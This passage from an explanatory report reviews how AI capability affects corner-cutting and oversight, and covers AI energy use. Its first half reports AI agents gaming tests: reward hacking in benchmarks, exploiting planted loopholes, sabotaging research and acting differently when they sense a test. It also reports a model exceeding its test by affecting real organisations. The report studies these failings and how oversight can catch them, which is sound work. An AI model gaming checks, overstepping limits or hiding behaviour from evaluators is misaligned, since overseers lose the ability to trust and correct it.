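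Training may explain much of the difference. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and the first, most expensive stage of training. In post-training, V3 learned mainly from example answers and R1-Zero from reinforcement learning. V3's exploit rate was 0.6% and R1-Zero's was 13.9%, and the difference appeared in all four kinds of task. This is the benchmark's closest comparison to one that varies only training pressure, but the models' post-training also differed in other ways, and R1-Zero solved slightly more tasks.

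The harder variants are a better-controlled comparison because they had the same shortcuts, with more data, tighter limits and additional checks. The typical honest solution needed 23 tool calls instead of 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models. For models that started at zero, the individual rises were too small to be statistically significant, but all 13 rates would be very unlikely to rise by chance. A low exploit rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on hard ones.

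Thaman also linked tasks into chains, in which each step used the results of the one before. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two steps, rose gradually up to four, jumped at five and then leveled off. The fifth step was the first that the grader judged by criteria the agent couldn't check. This suggests that length matters partly because long tasks eventually include steps where an agent can't check whether honest work will succeed.

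When Thaman protected the grading files and verified each step, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The share of tasks solved hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. So most of this corner-cutting wasn't needed to solve the tasks. Thaman expects these protections to help less in future, as models become better at finding subtle exploits.

### Planting loopholes in games

Games make it easier to vary difficulty while keeping everything else the same. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted loopholes in text games and had software record every use of them. For instance, agents could find a file containing the solution or exploit a bug in the rules.

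For most models and games, harder puzzles led to more hacking. The researchers made the word game Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses. This also made the game shorter, so greater length can't explain the hacking there.

Averaged across the full set of games, each of 12 models used a loophole in between 8.5% and 28.5% of its three-game runs. A model's skill at the games was a poor predictor of how often it did so. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won the most games when it played honestly (58%) and Gemma 4 31B won the fewest (40%), but they used loopholes at similar rates, 9.5% and 9.0%.

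A model that had once used a loophole usually did so again in later games if it could remember the earlier ones. Telling models not to hack made them do it less often but didn't stop it entirely. The software counted any reading of a hidden solution file as a hack, though, so it may have included agents that were exploring an unfamiliar file system rather than trying to cheat.

### When training pays for the shortcut

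All these benchmarks tested models that were already trained. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) also controlled the training. They gave models of several sizes the same amount of training on programming problems and based their rewards on an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes.

The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), ended with a hack rate of 8%. The rate was 48% at 7 billion parameters and 65% at 14 billion. Models below some threshold between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters seem unable to learn the trick, but three sizes are too few to locate that threshold.

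This looks like the opposite of *SpecBench*, where stronger models had smaller gaps, probably because this training repeatedly rewarded shortcuts and the larger models were better at learning whatever was rewarded. Early in training, the 14-billion-parameter model's pass rate on the complete tests also rose, reaching 49%. It then fell to 12%, while the model's pass rate on the flawed tests reached 86%. Karwowski and colleagues found the same rise and fall in their simulated worlds.

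Partway through training, Beigi and colleagues switched the reward to the complete tests, and the hack rate dropped from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. After 80 steps they brought back the flawed tests. Hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time, so training on the complete tests had reduced the behavior without removing the ability.

They also closed two of the three loopholes while training continued. The models switched to the third, and hacking through it reached between 49% and 61%. Thaman's fixes worked much better, but Thaman applied them to finished models, which could no longer learn to exploit whatever loopholes remained.

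### Falling rates in newer models

Reward hacking has not consistently increased with each new generation of models, as we would expect if capability always made it worse. *EvilGenie* found no significant trend over time across the models it tested, and a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models.

Gabor and colleagues caution that their puzzles stayed the same while the models improved, so hacking may have moved to harder tasks rather than declined. The rise in hacking on Thaman's harder variants makes that quite plausible.

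Developers' own reports, called system cards, contain some larger falls in hacking rates. In one test from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, models attempt impossible tasks on a computer screen, so any apparent success must be a hack. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the card, gives rates of 13.3% for Mythos Preview and 24.0% for the less capable Claude Opus 4.6. When the instructions discouraged hacking, the rates were 3.8% and 31.6%. *Section 4a*, from the same notes, gives 20.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 under those instructions. On impossible coding problems the improvement was smaller, from 45.0% to 37.5% without those instructions and from 37.5% to 20.0% with them.

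No model can complete an impossible task honestly, however capable it is. A newer model that hacks less on such tasks must be more willing to fail or to report the problem. So part of the improvement between generations comes from something other than competence, presumably how the developer trained the model.

The direction isn't uniform, even within one company. In a test of whether a model would continue sabotaging research that was already under way, Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for its predecessor, Opus 4.6, according to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 says the model behaved better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures but not as well as the company's more capable recent models. Anthropic also reports that a later model, Mythos 5.1, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

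Giving a model more ways to act can also expose behavior that ordinary tests miss. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). It couldn't have reached them without internet access, which the institute no longer leaves on by default.

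Falling rates of corner-cutting may also make newer models look better than they are if those models can tell when someone is testing them. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, judges Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Mythos 5.2 also treats situations as tests more often. Anthropic found that this awareness shaped a choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little idea of how much the awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that information, it is hard to know how far a low rate in testing will hold in ordinary use.

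### Better workers with bigger jobs

Greater skill tends to reduce corner-cutting on a fixed task if training doesn't reward the shortcut, but the evidence for this is moderate. *SpecBench* compares different models, which vary in training as well as skill, and much of the gap it reports comes from unfinished work. The experiments on difficulty are more convincing, because they hold the model fixed and show that it cheats more as honest success becomes harder. A more skilled model should find the same task easier and so cheat less. When training does reward the shortcut, as in the experiments by Beigi and colleagues and some of those by Pan and colleagues, greater skill makes the problem worse.

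The opposing effect is that people give better systems bigger jobs. Anthropic has compared this to mountaineering, where clients hire a more capable guide for more dangerous climbs. The effect depends partly on whether longer tasks with more unchecked parts lead to more corner-cutting. *SpecBench* and Thaman's chains both provide evidence that they do, though neither fully separates the effect of length from the effects of difficulty and limited checking.

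None of these benchmarks measured the other claim, that greater skill causes people to delegate such tasks, because the researchers chose the tasks. The claim is still plausible, since people can't delegate work to a model that can't do it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, reports that the models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

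The trend in *SpecBench* gives a rough idea of how the two effects might balance. Suppose a new model reduces the 90th-percentile gap by 10 points on any given task, a figure invented for the example. If its users then hand over tasks k times as long, the gap changes by

27 × log₁₀(k) − 10 points.

| How much longer the new tasks are | Change in the gap |
|---|---|
| Same length | −10 points |
| 2 times | −2 points |
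| 2.3 times | about 0 |
| 5 times | +9 points |
| 10 times | +17 points |

The users would lose the whole benefit once their tasks were about 2.3 times as long. This assumes that the trend across 30 different tasks also holds when one team lengthens its own tasks, but the trend fits the data loosely, so there is little reason to trust that assumption. The estimate also assumes that the number of tests stays the same. A team that added good tests as its tasks grew might keep most of the improvement, at least where the model was able to do the work. To measure the balance directly, researchers would have to let people choose which tasks to give each model and then audit all the work the models returned.

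## Drawing up the account for human oversight

People who give a better system longer tasks also have to decide how much of its work to check. When coding agents made mistakes every few minutes, people had little choice but to check, because unchecked work was useless. Agents now often do well without checks, so people can save time by giving up some human oversight.

For example, suppose a software team spends $50 of an engineer's time on each review. A review catches 80% of faulty changes, and a faulty change that gets through costs $1,000 to repair. If 20% of an agent's changes are faulty, a review saves 0.2 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $160 on average, well above its cost. If a better agent gets only 5% of changes wrong, a review saves $40 on average, so the team does better by skipping it.

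That decision is sensible unless the agent also makes a rare, expensive mistake that the team hasn't seen yet. Suppose one change in 100,000 destroys customers' data at a cost of $10 million, and a review would catch that 80% of the time too. This adds $80 to the value of every review, so the team should have kept reviewing. But after 500 changes, the team has only about a 0.5% chance of having seen such a mistake, so a good record is much better evidence about common faults than about rare and expensive ones.

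Oversight depends on reviewers' time, on the *legibility* of the work (how easily a person can follow what the system did and why), and on the chance to step in before an action takes effect. One can be present without the others. A bank's agent could explain every payment in plain English, but reviewers might not have time to read the explanations, or might read them a week after the money was sent.

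### How long agents work alone

OpenAI's agents finished 23% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention in March 2026, and 46% in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate.

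Anthropic instead estimates how much of its AI research and development work Claude leads, which means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. It puts the share at 26% for August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies partly on ratings that Claude itself produced.

Reviewers are clearly short of time. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays. A researcher who spent two hours a day checking the agents' work would have less than three minutes for each hour of it. For more than two thirds of the researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once.

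Running time is a crude measure, as *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out about an earlier figure. Running time doesn't count discoveries or successful experiments, or show how much of the output anyone read. To find that out, a company would need to record the share of AI-written code that a person reviewed and the share of agents' actions that a person approved.

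Even a record of approvals can mislead. If an engineer approves 98 of every 100 requests, the agent may nearly always be right, or the engineer may have stopped reading. Slipping in a few requests that should be refused would help tell the two cases apart.

Giving people the chance to step in takes time. If an agent asks for permission twelve times during a job and waits 15 minutes for each answer, the job takes three hours longer. If only two of the twelve actions are hard to undo, asking about those two alone cuts the wait to half an hour and keeps most of the protection. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company also still make the larger decisions, including what research to prioritize and whether to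 scale, pause or deploy systems.

### Reading a time horizon

The best-known measure of what agents can do alone is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

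This doesn't mean that people can leave an agent alone for 27 hours. By definition, a model fails about half the tasks at its horizon, so someone has to check which ones it failed.

The trend is also more certain than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

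In ordinary work, people have to step in much sooner than the benchmark suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success. Those estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Researchers disagree about how to interpret this gap. Naam uses it to argue against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. It also means that skipping review because of a benchmark result would be a mistake.

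### A proof that nobody could read

Greater capability can also make checking easier. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A person reading full-time at ten seconds a line would need more than 23 years to finish it.

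The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A shorter version of 76,000 lines appeared on November 25. At the same reading speed, it would take just over five weeks to read. Michael Rubinstein (2026), an outside mathematician, confirmed both versions with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

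Lean can do this because its core is a fairly small program that accepts a step only if it follows from what came before by fixed rules. The length of the proof and the honesty or skill of whoever wrote it therefore hardly matter to the human reviewer. People still have to trust the small program and make sure the theorem it checked is the Riemann hypothesis, but that is a far smaller job than reading the proof.

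So the checker saved the reviewers almost all of their time, even though the first version was practically illegible. Within five days, mathematicians had the shorter version, which was somewhat more legible. People could always have stepped in, because a wrong proof does no harm until someone relies on it.

Most work lacks these advantages. A hospital can't write down "the patients were well looked after" in a form that a computer could check line by line, and an agent that changes a patient's medication has an immediate effect in the real world.

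### Using AI to check AI

Where no proof checker exists, another AI system may be able to do some of the reviewing. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

AI-assisted code review has found serious faults in widely used software. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits using OpenAI and Google models (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026).

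Some kinds of checking may even be easier to automate than the work itself. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). The comparison is only suggestive, because watching a training run isn't the same as reviewing another agent's code.

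Another approach is interpretability research, which studies the internal activity of neural networks to work out how they produce their answers. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of these mechanisms. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such tools. Google DeepMind's team had already described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

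This is progress on legibility, and Anthropic also uses it to investigate why a model misbehaved. But the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard. The team changed direction partly out of concern that reading what models write will catch fewer problems as the models become more capable.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has evidence that this concern is justified. *Monitorability* is its term for how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI tracked the properties that monitorability depends on while testing models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. Models can therefore become harder for people to oversee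 even as they get better at reviewing work.

An earlier AISI report, *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into audits before a system is deployed, monitoring while it runs and investigations after an incident. Legibility helps with all three, but only audits and monitoring give people a chance to prevent the harm. A company that drops live monitoring because it keeps good logs may not realize that it has lost one of those chances.

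### Where checking falls behind

OpenAI's mathematical work from October 2026 was harder to check than the Riemann proof. The company released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A computer couldn't check the other 400 or so in the same way. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, and it made further corrections later in the month. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it includes only errors that somebody had found.

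Scientists in other fields also seem to be producing ideas faster than they can test them. For *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and the UK. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking.

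A growing backlog can be useful, because a scientist with time for ten experiments may do better by choosing them from forty ideas than from only ten. It becomes a problem if people rely on hypotheses that nobody has tested, or if choosing among the forty takes as long as the experiments. The survey asked scientists for their own impressions, and a quarter of them reported the opposite trend, so it suggests that the bottleneck has shifted but doesn't show that science as a whole has become less reliable.

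Even the people who measure AI have this problem. To calculate a time horizon, METR needs to know how long skilled people take to do each task. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' work and easily cost over a million dollars. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be about ten times longer in a year. Timing people on tasks ten times as long would take 32,000 hours, or about 16 years of one person's full-time work.

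In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A verifiable task has an answer that someone can check reliably, such as a proof or a program with good tests. An open-ended task, such as choosing a research direction, has no agreed answer, and people may not know for years whether the choice was good. Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on changes in people and organizations than on capability.

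Such a gap might form because developers can use reinforcement learning wherever a computer can score the result, so they can train models on millions of checked attempts at mathematics and code. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the measures on which progress has sped up are concentrated in these two areas, and warns that the speedup may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

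METR's latest tests mostly support this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both tasks involve checking, since the model has to design a test in one and judge someone else's reasoning in the other. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Performance on open-ended work can improve and still fall further behind performance on verifiable work. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

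If the gap is real, it matters more for oversight than for output, because people most need help reviewing work that can't be checked easily, and AI reviewers are probably weakest there too. The same problem arises within programming, where Zhao and colleagues found that visible tests overstated the quality of work most on long tasks.

### When output grows faster than review

Suppose a company's agents write 100 software changes a week, and its engineers can review all of them. Every four months, the weekly number of changes doubles while the engineers' capacity grows by 20%. The agents also improve, so the share of faulty changes starts at 10% and halves every four months. The engineers randomly pick which changes to review and catch every fault in the ones they read.

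| Months | Changes per week | Engineers can review | Share reviewed | Faulty changes written | Faulty changes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 200 | 120 | 60% | 10 | 4 |
| 8 | 400 | 144 | 36% | 10 | 6.4 |
| 12 | 800 | 173 | 22% | 10 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 207 | 13% | 10 | 8.7 |

The agents become sixteen times more reliable and the engineers review twice as many changes as before, yet the number of faults that get through rises from none to almost nine a week. The company may still be better off, because it now gets about 1,590 fault-free changes a week instead of 90. That depends on how much harm the faults do. The extra software is worth having if the faults are nine misaligned buttons, but not if they are nine leaks of medical records.

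If an AI reviewer added in month 16 reads every change, catches 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, it flags 8 faulty changes and 159 sound ones each week. The engineers can read all 167, so two faults get through each week, down from 8.7.

Four months later, the agents write 3,200 changes a week. The same AI reviewer flags 327 of them, but the engineers can read only 249. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 7.5% for the engineers to read every flagged change. An AI reviewer that flags few enough changes for them to read today therefore has to keep improving as the agents write more.

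The reviewer also has to find the faults that the writing agent is likely to make. Suppose the two systems have similar training, and the reviewer cannot detect half of the writing agent's faults but catches 80% of the rest. Of the ten faults in month 16, it would then catch four and miss six.

AI reviewers can close the gap if they catch most of the writer's faults and raise few enough false alarms that people can follow up on their reports. The company also needs a way to measure how many faults the reviewers miss. Lean meets these conditions extremely well for proofs, because a faulty step has a precise definition. For open-ended work, reviewers may not agree on what counts as a fault.

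Even for software, measuring how many faults the AI reviewer misses takes some care. In month 16 the engineers have time for about 40 reviews a week beyond the flagged changes. If they spent that time reading unflagged changes at random, they would find one of the two missed faults about once every 18 weeks. Planting known faults is quicker. If the AI reviewer caught 40 of 50 planted faults, the company could be fairly confident that the reviewer catches between 67% and 89% of faults like those. The company would learn little about kinds of fault that nobody had thought to plant.

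## Drawing up the account for energy and the environment

Every coding agent runs on electricity, and so does every AI reviewer that checks its work. The energy each task takes has fallen very quickly, but total use keeps rising, because

total energy = number of tasks × energy per task.

Greater efficiency reduces the energy each task uses. It usually makes tasks cheaper too, so people ask for more of them. This rise in use, called *rebound*, offsets part or all of the energy saving.

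The size of the rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly use responds to price. Suppose that e is constant and that the price of a task follows the energy it takes. If efficiency improves by a factor g, the price falls to 1/g of what it was, the number of tasks grows by a factor of gᵉ, and total energy changes by a factor of gᵉ ÷ g, or gᵉ⁻¹. For a tenfold improvement:

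| Elasticity (e) | Number of tasks | Total energy | Share of the expected saving lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 0.1 times | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times | 24% |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged | 100% |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times | 340% |

When e is above 1, greater efficiency increases total energy use. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it in *The Coal Question* (1865). Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they needed per ton of iron to less than a third, yet between 1830 and 1863 their total coal use grew tenfold. A threefold gain in efficiency would produce that rise in the formula only if e were about 3.1. That is a very strong response to price, and price probably wasn't the only cause, since railways and iron ships would have raised the demand for iron anyway.

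The same caution applies to AI. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Electricity use at AI-focused data centers still rose 50% in 2025. If energy per task fell exactly tenfold that year, the centers did about 15 times as much work, and the formula would put e at roughly 1.2. But this isn't a measured elasticity, because the models also became able to do more, which raises demand regardless of energy per task, and because the centers train models as well as run them.

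### From one prompt to the power grid

The best measurement of a single query's energy use comes from Google. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025, about as much as nine seconds of television. The figure includes cooling and idle machines but leaves out training, outside networks and the user's own device. Energy per prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, mostly because of better models. Each prompt also needed much less machine time, so its cost probably fell too.

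A median says little about heavy use. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to count roughly the same equipment.

| Task | Energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Compared with a short chat answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 1 |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 14 times |
| Short video clip | 124 | 4.3–944 | 360 times |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 440 times |
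| One developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | 6,300 times |

The figures for agents are the least certain, because they come from two people's usage logs and estimates of the energy per unit of text. But even at the low end of the range, replacing a chat answer with an agent task uses well over 100 times as much energy, which more than cancels a 33-fold gain in efficiency. This isn't rebound in the narrow sense, because the agent is a new product rather than a cheaper version of the old one.

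An agent also does far more than answer a question. A 50-watt laptop uses 150 Wh in three hours, so an agent that replaced three hours of laptop work would use about as much energy as the laptop. The laptop's energy would be saved only if the person then switched it off, and most people would presumably use the time for something else.

Bahi scales these numbers up by noting that a billion people using 24 Wh each per day draw an average of one gigawatt (GW). If each person got twenty short chat answers a day, they would draw about 0.3 GW in total. Adding ten agent tasks each per day would raise the total to about 63 GW, close to the average power used by all the world's data centers in 2026.

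This helps explain a puzzle raised in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. People hear that their queries use almost no electricity, yet AI data centers may take around 12% of US electricity by 2030. The IEA calculates that ten billion queries a day, at a generous 1 Wh each, would use less than 1% of the electricity data centers now use. The rest must go to other work, such as training, video, agents and ordinary computing, but the companies that publish per-query figures haven't said how they will divide their planned capacity.

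Data centers of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, 17% more than the year before. In April 2026 the IEA projected 950 TWh for 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity. Its November outlook projects 1,000 TWh, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). That projection is based on governments' stated policies, including firmly developed plans that aren't yet in force. Shortages of chips and grid connections are limiting growth for now, and the IEA thinks demand could exceed its projections after 2030.

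### Neighbors and water

Data centers used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, but as much as 20% to 30% of the electricity in the regions where they cluster. The IEA expects them to account for almost half of the growth in US electricity demand to 2030.

The effects of water use are even more local. Elsworth and colleagues estimate that cooling consumes 0.26 milliliters of water, about five drops, for the median prompt, excluding the water that power stations use to generate the electricity. Google used 10.9 billion gallons of water in 2025, which the programmer Willison (2026) compares to the use of about 40 golf courses in California's Coachella Valley. That valley has 120 courses, so the amount is modest nationally, but it could matter a great deal to a town with a shrinking aquifer.

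Operators also face a tradeoff between water and electricity, because evaporating water cools machines with less power. Google plans to use air cooling at new sites where water is scarce, which protects the local supply but uses more electricity. Better chips and models relieve this tradeoff, since a prompt that produces less heat needs less water and electricity for cooling.

### What AI could save elsewhere

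The optimistic case rests mainly on the energy that AI could save outside data centers. According to the IEA, well-documented uses could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3% of final energy consumption. That is about 3,600 TWh, more than three times the November projection for data centers in 2030, although much of the savings would be in fuel rather than electricity.

In factories, AI can adjust production to waste less heat and material, which could cut energy costs by 3 to 10 percentage points in energy-intensive industries. On the grid, it can predict equipment failures and help existing lines carry more power, which reduces the need for new ones. Research on new materials might eventually save more, but a better battery reduces emissions only after someone manufactures it and people use it in place of something dirtier.

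Burning natural gas releases about 56 million tonnes of carbon dioxide per exajoule. As a rough estimate, if all the saved energy would have come from gas, the world would avoid about 730 million tonnes a year, about twice the 350 million tonnes that the IEA projects for data centers in 2035. If rebound offset half the energy saving, the remaining avoided emissions would roughly equal those from data centers.

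Rebound in factories is probably smaller than that. If energy makes up 20% of the cost of a steel beam and AI cuts the energy per beam by 10%, the price falls by only 2%. Even if the price elasticity e is 1.5, sales rise by about 3%, so total energy use falls by about 7%. Rebound is strongest where efficiency cuts most of the price, as it does for AI itself.

The larger doubt is whether the savings will happen. The IEA's estimate assumes that companies overcome barriers to using AI, and the energy companies it surveyed named a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier. AI can also make oil and gas cheaper to find. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) notes that over 80% of studies portray AI's environmental effects as positive, but that most examine particular applications and neglect AI's effects on the wider economy.

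Some savings have been measured, mostly inside data centers. In 2016 DeepMind reported that its software had cut the energy used to cool a Google data center by 40%. Elsworth and colleagues report that the emissions from Google's electricity fell between 2023 and 2024 even though the company used more electricity. Their calculation gives Google credit for the clean energy it buys, which lowers the 2024 figure to 94 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The grids that supply its data centers averaged 345 grams, only 6% less than in 2023.

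### A cost that is only partly priced

In the hypothetical treatment room, the objective left out staff rest. Energy is different because the operator pays for it, which gives companies a strong reason to use less per task. But the price often leaves out the damage from carbon emissions, and sometimes the cost to neighbors, so the objective only partly specifies the value of the environment.

A data center can raise or lower other people's electricity bills, depending on how much spare capacity the grid has. Suppose a million households share $1 billion a year in fixed grid costs, or $1,000 each, and a new data center contributes $200 million a year. If the grid has spare capacity, each household's share falls to $800. But if the data center needs new lines and power stations that cost $400 million a year, each household's share rises to $1,200. A tariff that charged the data center the full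 $400 million would keep each household's share at $1,000. The IEA likewise concludes that data centers don't necessarily raise prices, and that regulators decide who pays for the upgrades.

A carbon price covers harm that crosses borders. At $100 a tonne and 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, it would add about half a cent to the cost of a 150 Wh agent task, which would deter hardly anyone from using an agent. But it would also add 3.5 cents to each kilowatt-hour, which could easily change whether a developer chooses gas or wind. A carbon price would therefore do more to clean up AI's electricity than to reduce its use.

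Grid operators can also set a hard limit. In the Canadian province of Alberta, developers asked to connect 16 GW of data centers, more than the province's peak demand, and the operator temporarily capped new connections at 1.2 GW. In Texas, where record demand is 85 GW, requests from large users, mostly data centers, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026. Developers will never build many of these projects. Other developers are avoiding the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site, which the IEA expects to supply around 15 to 27 GW by 2030. A limit that protects the grid can therefore harm air quality and the climate.

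Residents have begun to set their own limits. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

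Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, found that 77% of voters opposed the projects and that citizens, not officials, had started more than half of the measures. Organizers talked about utility bills, water and air pollution, and a history of placing polluting industry in Black neighborhoods. The 77% probably overstates opposition nationwide, because towns where people were already angry were more likely to hold a vote.

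These votes gave communities the bargaining power they had lacked to defend local values. But a ban also blocks projects that would have covered their full costs and lowered bills, and it does little for the climate if the developer builds in the next county.

Some governments have meanwhile been lowering costs for data centers. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites research projecting that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers will cost nearly $3.3 billion. James Talarico, who won the state's Senate race, wants to end the exemption.

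### Whether growth itself is the problem

O'Neill and colleagues argue that correcting individual prices won't be enough. They belong to the post-growth school, which holds that rich countries should stop treating growth in gross domestic product (GDP) as a goal. On their account, economic activity is tightly linked to energy and material use, and extra income adds little to well-being once people's needs are met. If AI makes factories much more efficient, they expect companies to use the savings to produce more. If AI makes growth explosive, the increase in production could outweigh all the gains in efficiency.

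One proposal is *satisficing*, which means meeting several needs adequately without pushing any one goal to the extreme. For AI, this could include caps on data centers' energy use, budgets for computing power, and taxes that charge users for environmental damage. A cap limits total energy use however large e is in the formula, so rebound can't push use above it.

The IEA estimates that AI-driven growth would raise world energy demand by only 1% to 4% in 2035, because the growth would come mostly in knowledge-based services and rich countries, where extra output needs relatively little energy. Energy policy and technology matter much more in its analysis. Many economists would add that governments should charge for environmental damage and let the economy grow, much as Bhagwati recommended correcting a distortion instead of giving up growth.

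The reply is persuasive for the moderate growth that the IEA modeled, but less so for the explosive growth that worries O'Neill and colleagues. Suppose energy use rises with the square root of output. A 5% larger economy would then need about 2.5% more energy, which better technology could offset, but an economy ten times as large would need about 3.2 times as much. Any harm to the climate would depend on how much of that energy was clean.

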